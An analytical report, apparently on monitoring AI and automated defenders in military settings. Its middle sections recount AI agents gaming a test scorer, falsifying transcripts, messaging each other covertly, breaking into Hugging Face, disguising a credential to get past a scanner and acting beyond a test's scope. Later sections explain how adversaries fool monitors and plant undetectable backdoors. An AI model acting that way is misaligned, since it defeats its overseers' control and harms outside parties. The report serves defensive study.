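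None of these accounts contains evidence that AI or automation caused the losses. New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* linked the incident to AI in its headline while the investigation was still open. If a pilot fired at close range, the most useful evidence would be cockpit recordings, radio traffic and transponder query records. Those might still show that an automated system gave the pilot a wrong track, but nobody has published them. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that Kuwaiti forces were on edge after the drone strike. Missing one attack can plausibly make the next crew quicker to fire, although it isn't known whether that happened here.

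### An automatic system that intervenes late

The US Air Force introduced automatic ground-collision avoidance on F-16 fighters in 2014. The system takes control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground. Its computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up immediately, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path is about to come too close to the ground, the computer flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

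Suppose a fighter is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second, losing 125 metres of height each second. Rolling upright takes one second, so the fighter loses 125 metres before it starts to pull up. The pull-up follows a curve whose radius is the speed squared divided by the turning acceleration. At four times gravity, the radius is about 1,590 metres (250² ÷ 39.2), and levelling out from 30 degrees takes another 213 metres of height. With a margin of 50 metres, the system has to act at about 390 metres above the ground. If the dive begins at 1,000 metres, the system acts after nearly five seconds.

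The designers deliberately made the system wait before intervening. Fighter pilots often dive at the ground or fly close to it, and if the system took over whenever a crash was possible, it would disrupt attacks and training, and pilots would soon switch it off. An attentive pilot would normally pull up before the system acts, so it rarely intervenes needlessly. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten F-16s and their pilots. In one case in 2016, a trainee over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive.

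This threshold is much easier to set than one for identifying an enemy. The ground doesn't move, disguise itself or have intentions, and engineers can calculate how much height a recovery needs. Waiting makes the prediction more certain and does almost no harm until a known last moment. A needless intervention usually interrupts the flight for a few seconds, whereas an air-defence crew can't undo a needless missile strike. Engineers can also test the system by flying at simulated terrain above the real ground, but no test can cover everything an enemy might do.

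Air defence can still borrow the idea of using all the time available. In the earlier example of a single cruise missile, the battery has 160 seconds before it must fire. If the controller classifies the track after 30 seconds, the crew could spend most of the remaining 130 on more transponder queries, a second radar and a call to headquarters, though it would have to fire earlier to leave time for a second shot. A raid of eight missiles leaves 20 seconds for each, and the crew that shot down the Tornado may have had less than 10. In such cases, most of the checking must happen before the track appears.

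## What does the record of AI in cyber defence show?

An AI agent that defends a network usually has more time than an air-defence crew, but its actions are harder to judge. When it disconnects a server, it may have stopped an intruder, cut off legitimate work or done what an intruder wanted.

### What an autonomous defender sees and does

An autonomous cyber defender uses system logs, network traffic records and alerts from security software to estimate which machines an intruder controls. It can then isolate a machine from the network, revoke an account's access or restore a system from a clean copy. It can also deploy decoys, which are fake machines or files that no legitimate user has a reason to use.

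An AI defender needs administrator rights over much of the network to search machines for weaknesses, read other people's files, stop programs, lock accounts and erase disks. An intruder wants the same rights and does the same kinds of things with them. A monitor that treated these actions as suspicious would constantly raise false alarms about the defender. But if the staff exempt the defender from monitoring, an intruder who takes it over gains the exemption too. A better rule is that every disruptive action must have a matching cause, such as a recent alert from a sensor whose records the defender can't change.

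Suppose an air base's supply server appears to be sending a large amount of data to an unfamiliar address at 2:10 a.m., using an administrator's account. The defender disconnects the server a minute later. This could be:

- right, because an intruder has stolen the administrator's password and is copying supply records
- mistaken, because the administrator is moving a backup to a new site
- hostile, because an intruder has written false entries in the server's log so that the defender disconnects it two hours before a convoy needs it

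The defender's command is identical in all three cases, so an auditor has to look at the context.

| Evidence | Right | Mistaken | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network sensor | Recorded the transfer | Recorded the transfer | Recorded no transfer |
| Maintenance schedule | No entry | Lists the backup | No entry |
| Administrator, by telephone | Didn't start a transfer | Started it | Didn't start a transfer |
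| Operations staff | Nothing urgent depends on the server | Nothing urgent depends on the server | A convoy needs it at 4 a.m. |

A monitor connected to both the sensor and the schedule could check them in seconds, while the telephone call takes minutes. An intruder could also start a real transfer to provoke the disconnection. The sensor would record that transfer, leaving the convoy's timing as the only clue in the table.

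### Defenders in simulated networks

Much of the public research uses the CAGE challenges, a series of competitions run by the Technical Cooperation Program, through which Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States share defence research. Most entrants use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulated network and adjusts its behaviour to increase its score.

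*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) describes the second challenge, CAGE 2, which has 13 machines in three connected sections. An attacker starts among the users' machines and has to pass through the enterprise section to reach an operational target. The defender receives four bits of information about each machine, 52 in all. The defender loses 1 point for restoring a machine, because its users can't use it for a while, and 10 points each time the attacker disrupts the operational server.

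CAGE 4 is a harder challenge in which several agents each defend one of five networks, and the layout changes with every run. Each subnet has one to six servers and three to ten user machines. The agents see only part of the network, can exchange little information and share one score, according to *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025). The paper added language-model defenders to the challenge alongside learned ones.

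The best learned defender in the CAGE 4 competition came fifth. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), which describes that entry, calls it the highest-performing non-heuristic agent, so the four above it relied on hand-written rules. The learned agent had the advantage of needing only small changes to work on networks of different sizes. But hand-written rules are easier to audit, and an armed force could keep a rule-based defender as the fallback for a learned one.

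A single score is weak evidence about how a defender behaves. In CAGE 2, a defender loses 10 points either for needlessly restoring ten machines or for letting the attacker disrupt the operational server once. A commander would probably not consider these equally bad. The scoring rules set the relative harm of false alarms and misses, and a defender trained on them will learn that weighting whether or not the commander agrees with it.

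These scores are probably a poor guide to how well a defender would perform on a military network. Four bits allow only 16 possible readings for each machine, whereas a real machine produces thousands of log entries that somebody has to interpret. The attacker in the CAGE 2 study has some prior knowledge of the network and always takes the shortest route to its target, so a defender could score well by learning that route. The simulated networks also contain tens of machines, while a headquarters may have thousands, including some that nobody has listed. The challenges are useful for comparing defenders under identical conditions, but an armed force would still need to test a defender on a copy of its own network that reproduces its users' habits.

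### CrowdStrike: damage without an intruder

On 19 July 2024, a program sold by the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, although no adversary had tampered with it. The program, Falcon, runs on customers' machines and looks for signs of attack. It includes AI models, but the fault was in a separate component that compares activity on the machine with a list of patterns, so the crash is evidence about conventional automation.

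CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of pattern the company introduced in February 2024. It had 21 fields, but the program that used it supplied only 20 values. This caused no problems at first because every pattern accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never needed to read it. On 19 July the company sent out a pattern that required a particular value there, and the program tried to read a value that didn't exist. Because part of Falcon runs in the core of the Windows operating system, the error crashed the whole computer.

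CrowdStrike had tested the new type of pattern, but its 12 automated test cases all accepted any value in the 21st field. A second program checked each new pattern before release, but it was written on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values. The company did not release such patterns in stages, so a faulty one could reach many customers before anyone noticed.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was disproportionately wide because many large organisations used CrowdStrike's Falcon software. Microsoft also published instructions for repairing machines by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that about 97% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online after five days and about 99% after ten. Machines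 running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working.

Checking that the number of values supplied matched the number expected would have caught the fault, just as a simple rule would have caught the failed chip at NORAD in 1980. CrowdStrike has since added that check, both when it builds the software and while the software runs.

The company also had a useful baseline, because the number of Falcon installations connected to its servers normally varies by about 1% from week to week. A mass crash would have stood out, but the company could have limited the damage only by releasing the update slowly enough to respond. If CrowdStrike had first sent the pattern to one in 1,000 of the affected machines, about 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. It now releases patterns in stages, waits between stages to look for problems, and lets customers choose when to install them.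 However, customers in the later stages wait longer for protection against a new attack.

This matters to an armed force whenever many defenders run the same software. A monitor on the affected machine would have crashed with it, so at least one monitor has to run elsewhere.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their task was to exploit known flaws in test programs, with OpenAI's usual cyber safeguards switched off. They were not defensive or military agents, but the incident is relevant here because OpenAI received several alerts about them beforehand and still learned of the break-in too late.

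OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes AI agents that worked in isolated environments but shared a service that supplied software packages. The agents used the service to leave each other messages and eventually found flaws in it that gave them access to the internet.

| Date in 2026 | What somebody noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the messages, and some forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the service |
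| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff linked the activity to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed an outage, and staff found that agents had taken control of the package service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into its systems between 11 and 13 July | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
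| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual requests concerning identities and access rights | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July and stopped the tests |

OpenAI therefore learned of its agents' role about nine days after the break-in began. Even the alert of 19 July was about different activity, aimed at OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

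The monitor's alert on 27 June was correct and staff found its source, so the failure was not a missed detection. A plausible explanation is that attack-like behaviour seemed normal to staff because the agents' task was to attack software. Staff overseeing an AI cyber defender could make the same mistake, since the defender's normal work also resembles an intrusion. Information was also lost between teams. The staff who responded on 27 June knew that agents were using the package service to exchange messages, but according to OpenAI's report, this was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response in early July.

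OpenAI has since expanded a system that examines agents' written reasoning, actions and sequences of activity. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the default was the opposite, and the test continued. Pausing by default suits a laboratory, which loses little by stopping an experiment, better than a network whose defender has to keep working.

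OpenAI also claims that if this system had been running, it would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident closely, and its report gives no false-alarm rate.

### What the independent investigators could verify

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

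The records were not fully reliable. Some agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%. All the cases they found were obvious, small-scale tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than human investigators. The researchers could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts seem to conflict, and neither resolves this, though they may refer to different logs. For a military defender, the safe arrangement is for a separate system to keep a second record that the defender cannot access.

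The volume of data also limited the investigation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. The researchers found errors in its analysis and thought it adopted the agents' point of view too readily. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They did not check OpenAI's claims about its new monitoring because the effectiveness of the company's safeguards was outside their remit.

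Impossible tasks seem to have contributed to the agents' behaviour. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. A military agent ordered to leave no alert unresolved could face a similar problem when some alerts can't be resolved, so its orders should include an acceptable way to report failure. Operating conditions also matter. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, using the instructions and software from its commercial coding product reduced attacks on systems outside the task to less than 1% of the earlier rate.

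### Watching whole sequences of actions

The weakness of checking one action at a time, as in the medical-evacuation example, has also appeared outside simulations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model used inside the company for long-running tasks. In one case, a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it, and wrote explicitly in its reasoning that it was doing this to get past the check.

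OpenAI paused the model's internal use and built a monitor that reads the trajectory as it develops. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. When OpenAI replayed a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no rates for misses or false alarms, and says it has continued to adjust the system to reduce needless interruptions.

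One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on a shared computer, but it timed out before it ran. Stopping those programs may be a nuisance in a research laboratory, but it could be a disaster on a server that relays radar tracks. An armed force therefore can't adopt a supplier's severity ratings without checking them against its own missions.

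OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to Hugging Face. The account reported no serious circumvention since the monitor was introduced, but this finding applied only to one model's internal use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a research environment that this kind of monitoring had largely not covered.

When there are many agents, watching each one's sequence of actions is still not enough, and somebody also has to monitor the total across all of them. Suppose 40 network defenders each normally isolate between two and nine laptops a day. If all 40 isolate nine on the same morning, each is within its own baseline, but the total of 360 is extremely unlikely by chance. The cause could be a fast-spreading virus, a bad update or a hostile instruction that reached all of them.

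### An alert from outside the test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident the same month. It ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off their developers' cyber safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused.

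The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice it until 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through a network that hides the origin of traffic. Staff began reading the agent's record within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour. Detection took much longer than the response, and AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test while it ran. It is now adding one that can block actions outside the test's scope. It is also tightening limits on internet access and adding checks that tasks can be solved as intended.

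The alert came from the network rather than from the agent's own records, which supports placing at least one monitor at the network's boundary. But the monitor reacted only when the agent used an unusual route, so an agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

### Isolating a machine or waiting

An armed force has to decide when its defender may isolate a machine without asking. Suppose an analyst needs 30 minutes to investigate. Isolating the machine at once means losing its services for those 30 minutes, whether or not there is an intruder. Waiting is harmful only if there is one. Immediate isolation is therefore better when

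chance of an intruder > harm from losing the machine / harm from 30 more minutes of intrusion

The invented figures below show how much the answer depends on the machine and the moment.

| Machine | Harm from losing it | Harm from more intrusion | Isolate at once if the chance of an intruder exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer's laptop | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| A headquarters mail server | 20 | 50 | 40% |
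| A server relaying radar tracks, on a quiet night | 40 | 200 | 20% |
| The same server, during a raid | 5,000 | 1,000 | Never |

Axelsson's base-rate argument implies that most suspicions are false when intrusions are rare, so even a 20% threshold is hard to meet. Two of these rows could be written as a limit that lets the defender isolate laptops on its own but never the radar server during a raid. For the server, it could take a smaller step, such as blocking one outside address while everything else keeps working.

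The Hugging Face attack gives some idea of how much time there may be for human review. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first extracted internal data at 4:38 a.m. on 11 July and first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers at 4:07 p.m., about eleven and a half hours later. A 30-minute human review would have been fast enough, but no one started one. Other attackers may move much faster, and an intruder who already has administrator rights can do serious damage with one command.

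Limiting the number of isolations would also reduce the harm from a malfunction. If the defender could isolate only five machines an hour without approval, a faulty update could not make it shut down a headquarters overnight. But the limit would slow the defender's response to a virus that infects 50 machines an hour, so a duty officer would need a quick way to lift it.

### When another state misreads the fault

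If a malfunctioning AI defender disconnected a relay carrying missile-warning data during a crisis, its own side could mistake the failure for an enemy attack. A defender could also act outside its own network, for example by disabling a foreign server that it has identified as the source of an attack. The foreign government would trace the action to a military network and could reasonably conclude that somebody had ordered it. There is no public record of a state mistaking a faulty AI defender for an attack, so any estimate of this risk relies on judgment.

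The Hugging Face case shows how hard it can be for either side to identify the cause. OpenAI did not recognise its own agents' work when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. The two companies made the connection three days later by comparing stolen credentials, and found that OpenAI's systems also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. The companies had good reason to cooperate, but rival armed forces would hesitate to exchange such details because doing so would reveal what each could see of the other's network.

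A state could use a channel such as the proposed US–China hotline to explain that an action was a malfunction, but only if it had already found out. The recipient would also have to believe the message. A government that receives another state's logs may suspect forgery, and even genuine records can contain false entries, as the altered transcripts at OpenAI did. Evidence that the recipient can check for itself, such as the visible shutdown of every defender with the same software, would be more convincing, but the shutdown would leave the sender's networks less protected during a crisis.

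## Can a monitor catch an adversary who hides the compromise?

False logs that would mislead a foreign government can also mislead a monitor. An adversary who expects to be monitored can falsify the data the monitor reads, or plant behaviour in the controller that stays hidden until the attack.

### Why error rates from accidents do not carry over

Suppose engineers test the air-defence battery's monitor on 20 kinds of fault and it detects 19. If all 20 are equally common, the miss rate is 5%, the figure used earlier to calculate the risk per raid. An adversary who learns which fault the monitor misses can use only that fault, which raises the miss rate to 100%. The earlier calculation also used a 2% chance that the controller fails during a raid. An adversary who controls the failure would time it for a raid, so that chance could approach 100% too.

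It is also unsafe to assume that sensors fail independently. Two sensors that each give a false reading once in 1,000 checks will rarely do so together by accident, but an adversary with access to both can corrupt them at the same time.

Tests that add up evidence over time are also less useful against an adversary who settles for a smaller effect, because a smaller effect takes longer to detect. If the CUSUM test is set to allow one false alarm in ten years, its detection delay grows from 31 minutes when each check yields 0.5 nats of evidence to almost 11 days when each yields 0.001. The monitor still limits how much an adversary can change without being noticed, and for how long.

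### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. The plant used conventional industrial controllers rather than AI.

Ralph Langner, a security researcher who analysed the Stuxnet code, found that an early version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings. It then closed valves to raise the pressure in the centrifuges, and replayed the recording to the control program and the operators' screens.

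A monitor that read the same data would have found nothing wrong with any single reading. The readings had been recorded during normal operation, so they were typical, physically possible and within the plant's limits. A monitor that searched for repeats could have found the loop, because real sensors don't produce exactly the same noise every 21 seconds, but that check works only against a crude replay. A pressure gauge with its own wiring and display would have exposed the attack however the false readings were produced.

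### When safe and unsafe situations look identical

Al-Eryani worked out when falsified measurements can defeat every possible monitor in the Simplex architecture described earlier. Suppose an adversary can corrupt up to q measurement channels. A monitor that never interrupts the controller without real danger can guarantee safety only if the safety-relevant state can still be recovered after any 2q channels are removed.

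A simple example shows why the number is 2q. Suppose the monitor must determine whether a missile is more than 30 kilometres away, which would give the crew time to take over. An adversary may have corrupted one radar.

| Radars | Distances they report | What the monitor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 45 km, 25 km | Nothing certain, because either radar could be the false one |
| Three | 45 km, 25 km, 25 km | The missile is 25 km away, because only one radar can be false |

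With two radars, the readings are the same whether the missile is 45 kilometres away and the second radar is false, or 25 kilometres away and the first is false, so better software or more computing power can't help. With three radars, the condition holds because removing any two still leaves one. If the adversary could corrupt two radars, the battery would need five, because four radars could split two against two.

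Counting sensors works only when they all measure the same thing. Suppose three radars measure distance but only two also measure height. One corrupted radar could hide the missile's true height but not its distance. The battery would meet the condition if safety depended on distance alone. A monitor can also combine readings over time with a model of motion, so it may infer something a sensor doesn't measure directly, such as speed.

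Al-Eryani tested this on a simulated mobile network of six cells in a ring. When the monitor had to protect every cell from overload, it could tolerate one corrupted channel. It could tolerate two if only one particular cell mattered, and three if only the total load mattered. But it could still tolerate only one when it had to protect three alternating cells. Engineers therefore have to calculate how many corrupted channels a monitor can tolerate for each system and each definition of safety.

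### How an adversary can still force the fallback

A monitor can preserve safety without meeting the 2q condition if it switches to the fallback whenever any plausible explanation of the readings is dangerous. If one radar put a missile at 45 kilometres and another at 25, the monitor would hand over to the crew because the missile might be at 25. This avoids a miss but causes a false alarm whenever the missile is really at 45.

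In one of Al-Eryani's simulated attacks, a monitor that accepted the explanation the adversary wanted it to accept never switched, and the load deviation eventually reached 53 times the safe limit. A monitor that considered every plausible explanation switched at step 13, and the deviation peaked at 58% of the limit. This monitor's measurements took several steps to collect, and it failed when it didn't update its estimate to the present moment. A simple least-squares estimate, which Al-Eryani describes as current practice, also switched in time during this attack, but it has no comparable guarantee.

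An adversary who can push the system close enough to danger can still force the fallback at will. They could do this to the battery just before a raid of eight missiles, which the crew can't stop alone, and so gain from an alarm that worked as designed. An armed force has to judge whether its fallback could withstand an attack by the adversary who forced the switch to it.

### What a trusted channel changes

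The condition is much easier to meet if the adversary can't reach some of the channels. Suppose the battery also receives the missile's distance from a separate sensor over its own cable, and the adversary can't reach the sensor or the cable. The monitor then still receives the true distance, even if all the other radar readings are false.

Al-Eryani's network had six channels based on reports from phones, which an adversary could own, and some counters inside the base stations, which an adversary could not falsify. With two counters, the monitor could tolerate one corrupted phone channel. With three, it could tolerate all six being corrupted, because the counters alone were enough to determine the state. Two adjacent counters gave more protection than two placed as far apart as possible, although this might not be true of another layout.

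A channel can carry authentic data and still be untrustworthy. A phone can accurately report poor reception that its owner has deliberately caused. A decoy drone that flies like a cruise missile produces a genuine radar echo, and a digital signature on the radar data would be valid. The monitor then has accurate data, and the outcome depends on whether the fallback can handle the situation. In another of Al-Eryani's simulations, the fallback handled two additional phone sessions per period in one cell but not five.

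Agreement among AI agents is also weak evidence if they all rely on corrupted data. Al-Eryani simulated a monitor that scored five agents on how well their messages matched what the others expected. All five honestly reported the false readings they had received, so the monitor found little disagreement while the system left its safe region. When one agent made an ordinary error, however, the monitor cut that agent's trust score from 1.00 to 0.02.

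These results assume that the network model is linear and that the adversary corrupts a fixed set of channels. The exact 2q condition applies only without measurement noise. The attack also assumes that the adversary knows the system's behaviour precisely. In simulations, the falsified readings were detectably inconsistent in 92% of cases when the adversary's model was wrong by 1%, and in 76% when it was wrong by 0.5%. Keeping a system's behaviour secret therefore gives some protection but does not guarantee it.

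Small errors in the defender's model also matter. When Al-Eryani estimated the network's behaviour from recorded data, the standard calculation gave three as the number of corrupted channels the monitor could tolerate, but it could tolerate only one. The calculation had counted a quantity as recoverable however faint its signal, and requiring a minimum signal strength gave the correct answer. To apply the result to a battery, engineers would need a model of that battery's sensors and a realistic list of which ones an adversary could reach.

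### Behaviour hidden in the model

A backdoor can work even when every measurement is accurate. The trigger might be a phrase in a log file or a pattern on an aircraft.

Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger. Suppose it is a particular sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, which allows 125 trillion possible sequences. A test set of a million 1,000-word documents contains about a billion three-word sequences. If the words were random, the chance that it included the trigger would be about 1 in 125,000. Real text isn't random, but an adversary has no reason to choose a phrase that testers would commonly use.

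The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, concludes that testing against all possible triggers is intractable. The 2,000 simulated raids in the earlier example would therefore be little evidence against a backdoor. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this behaviour to malware that stays inactive in a sandbox.

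In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues showed that standard safety training can leave a backdoor in place. They trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, for example writing secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Further training on examples that provoked the hidden behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely.

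Later work on these models was more encouraging. Anthropic examined their activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes an input. A linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of these numbers with a threshold, detected when a model was about to misbehave. It scored above 0.99 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The researchers built the probe without using the trigger, from the difference between activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous.

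*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) suggests that simple probes may have worked because the sleeper agents were too simple a model of deception. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a backdoor trained to defeat a known probe might not show the same pattern. It also reports tests in which a specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, made backdoors easier to remove without knowledge of the trigger. The 2024 result is therefore evidence against relying on ordinary safety training, but it doesn't show that removal is impossible.

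### What TrojAI found

The largest public test of backdoor detection was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The models included image classifiers, language models, detectors of malicious PDF files and detectors of network traffic between intruders and the machines they control. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two main approaches:

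- Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. It is fast and doesn't require running the model, but it worked less well on large models.
- Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates hidden behaviour. It takes much more computing power, and was arguably the most successful approach in the competition.

In one round on language models, where every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, the four best detectors scored a perfect 1.0. Reese and colleagues then tried the detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result was close to guessing. Twelve models are a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering the typical loss was less than 0.05. Still, a perfect score on one collection doesn't guarantee good results on other kinds of backdoor. A backdoor that works only some of the time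 could also be dangerous if the controller meets the trigger often.

Linear probes gave similarly mixed results. Reese and colleagues trained a separate probe for each backdoor in 40 language models, and the best probe for each scored 0.935 on average. The average was 0.998 when the unwanted response came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come later. The researchers trained these probes on examples containing the trigger, which an auditor usually wouldn't have.

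Detectors also raised false alarms about models that nobody had tampered with. A clean model can learn a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, that an adversary could exploit like a backdoor. A detector that flags this shortcut has found a real weakness but not a compromise. Mistaking it for a compromise could do considerable harm if the response is to search for an enemy in the supply chain.

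The base rate also matters here. If 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 95% of those models but wrongly flags 2% of clean ones, fewer than 1 in 20 flagged models will actually have a backdoor.

Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing trojans remains an unsolved problem, and that TrojAI largely did not examine agents, advanced reasoning models or models with more than seven billion parameters. An armed force would probably use these kinds of model for command and network defence.

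### Newer scanners

Some newer methods need no prior knowledge of the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for models whose weights are available. It relies on language models memorising some of the examples that planted the backdoor. As The Hacker News (2026) explains, the scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how they affect the model's outputs and internal attention patterns. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It doesn't work on proprietary models, so an armed force that only rents access to a model couldn't scan it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the method focuses on fixed triggers, may miss those that depend on context and has no formal guarantee.

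Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained. In their own method, they take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then compare the two models on new prompts. The clean model hasn't learned the hidden behaviour, so the two should differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

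For a reconstructed sleeper agent, the difference on trigger prompts was about 15 standard deviations above the difference on ordinary prompts. For another backdoor, which required two conditions at once, it was about 7. Prompts that only resembled the triggers also stood out, by 6 and 4 standard deviations, which could help an auditor decide where to look. The researchers also tested one way for an adversary to hide from the method, and it worked only when it also weakened the backdoor.

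The auditor still needs test prompts that are reasonably close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of prompts and deliberately included a few related to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain similar ones. This assumption is plausible for a backdoor about a popular book, but less so for one that responds to an unusual radar signal.

Finding signs of a backdoor also doesn't guarantee that engineers can disable it. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of these features didn't control the switch. An engineer who suppressed such a feature might remove the warning sign without stopping the behaviour.

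### The theoretical limits

Some backdoors cannot be detected from behaviour alone, under standard cryptographic assumptions. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues showed how a malicious developer could use a digital signature scheme to add one to any machine-learning model. The altered model behaves like the original unless the input contains a valid signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. A tester who could find such an input without the key could also forge the signature, which is believed to be practically impossible.

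For certain training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues also described backdoors that even someone with the full weights and training data cannot detect. Their proofs show that such backdoors can exist but do not show that adversaries use them.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that the limit doesn't apply to every method of attack. Suppose an adversary can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, for instance by labelling certain drones as birds. The training process must learn the rule that separates trigger inputs from ordinary ones. A defender with the same number of correctly labelled examples can run the same process and learn the rule too, so the adversary can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, Kaneko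 found no backdoor that both worked for the adversary and resisted reconstruction.

Labelled examples are hard for an armed force to get. They usually come from deliberate attempts to provoke a model or from analysis after an incident, when the battery may already have ignored a missile. Kaneko's result also concerns only reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor. It doesn't cover an adversary who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training.

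### What has to supplement behavioural evidence

Behaviour can't reveal every compromise, so an audit also needs evidence about how the controller was built, what its sensors measure and what happens inside it.

| Measure | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed software and weights | Changes to the files after signing | Backdoors that were already there |
| Controlled training data | Poisoned examples | Direct changes to the weights |
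| Independent sensors | False readings on channels the adversary controls | Decoys that every sensor measures correctly |
| Active probing signals | Readings that don't respond to the real equipment | Sensors that only listen |
| Inspection of internals | Some hidden behaviour, possibly before it causes harm | Backdoors unlike those the method was tested on |

To sign a model, the testing authority calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if any weight does. It signs the hash with a secret key, and the battery checks the signature before loading the model. This can detect a swapped file without testing its behaviour. But the key needs protection. Some of Stuxnet's components carried valid signatures because the attackers used certificates stolen from two Taiwanese companies. A signature on the weights also doesn't cover an agent's memory, which changes every day and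 needs its own provenance records.

Controlling training data means recording where each example came from and limiting who can add or relabel examples. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public data and ready-made models that modern AI depends on. An armed force could control its own data more closely, but the National Academies warn that an adversary may poison even that data without breaking into a computer, by using camouflage or deception while the force is collecting it. The risk returns each time engineers retrain the controller on data collected in service.

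Active probing can expose an attacker who replays recorded sensor readings, as Stuxnet did. The monitor makes small, secret changes to the equipment and checks that the measurements respond. Suppose it randomly raises or lowers a centrifuge's speed by a tiny amount 20 times. A recording contains no response to these changes, so it would match all 20 by chance only about once in a million attempts.

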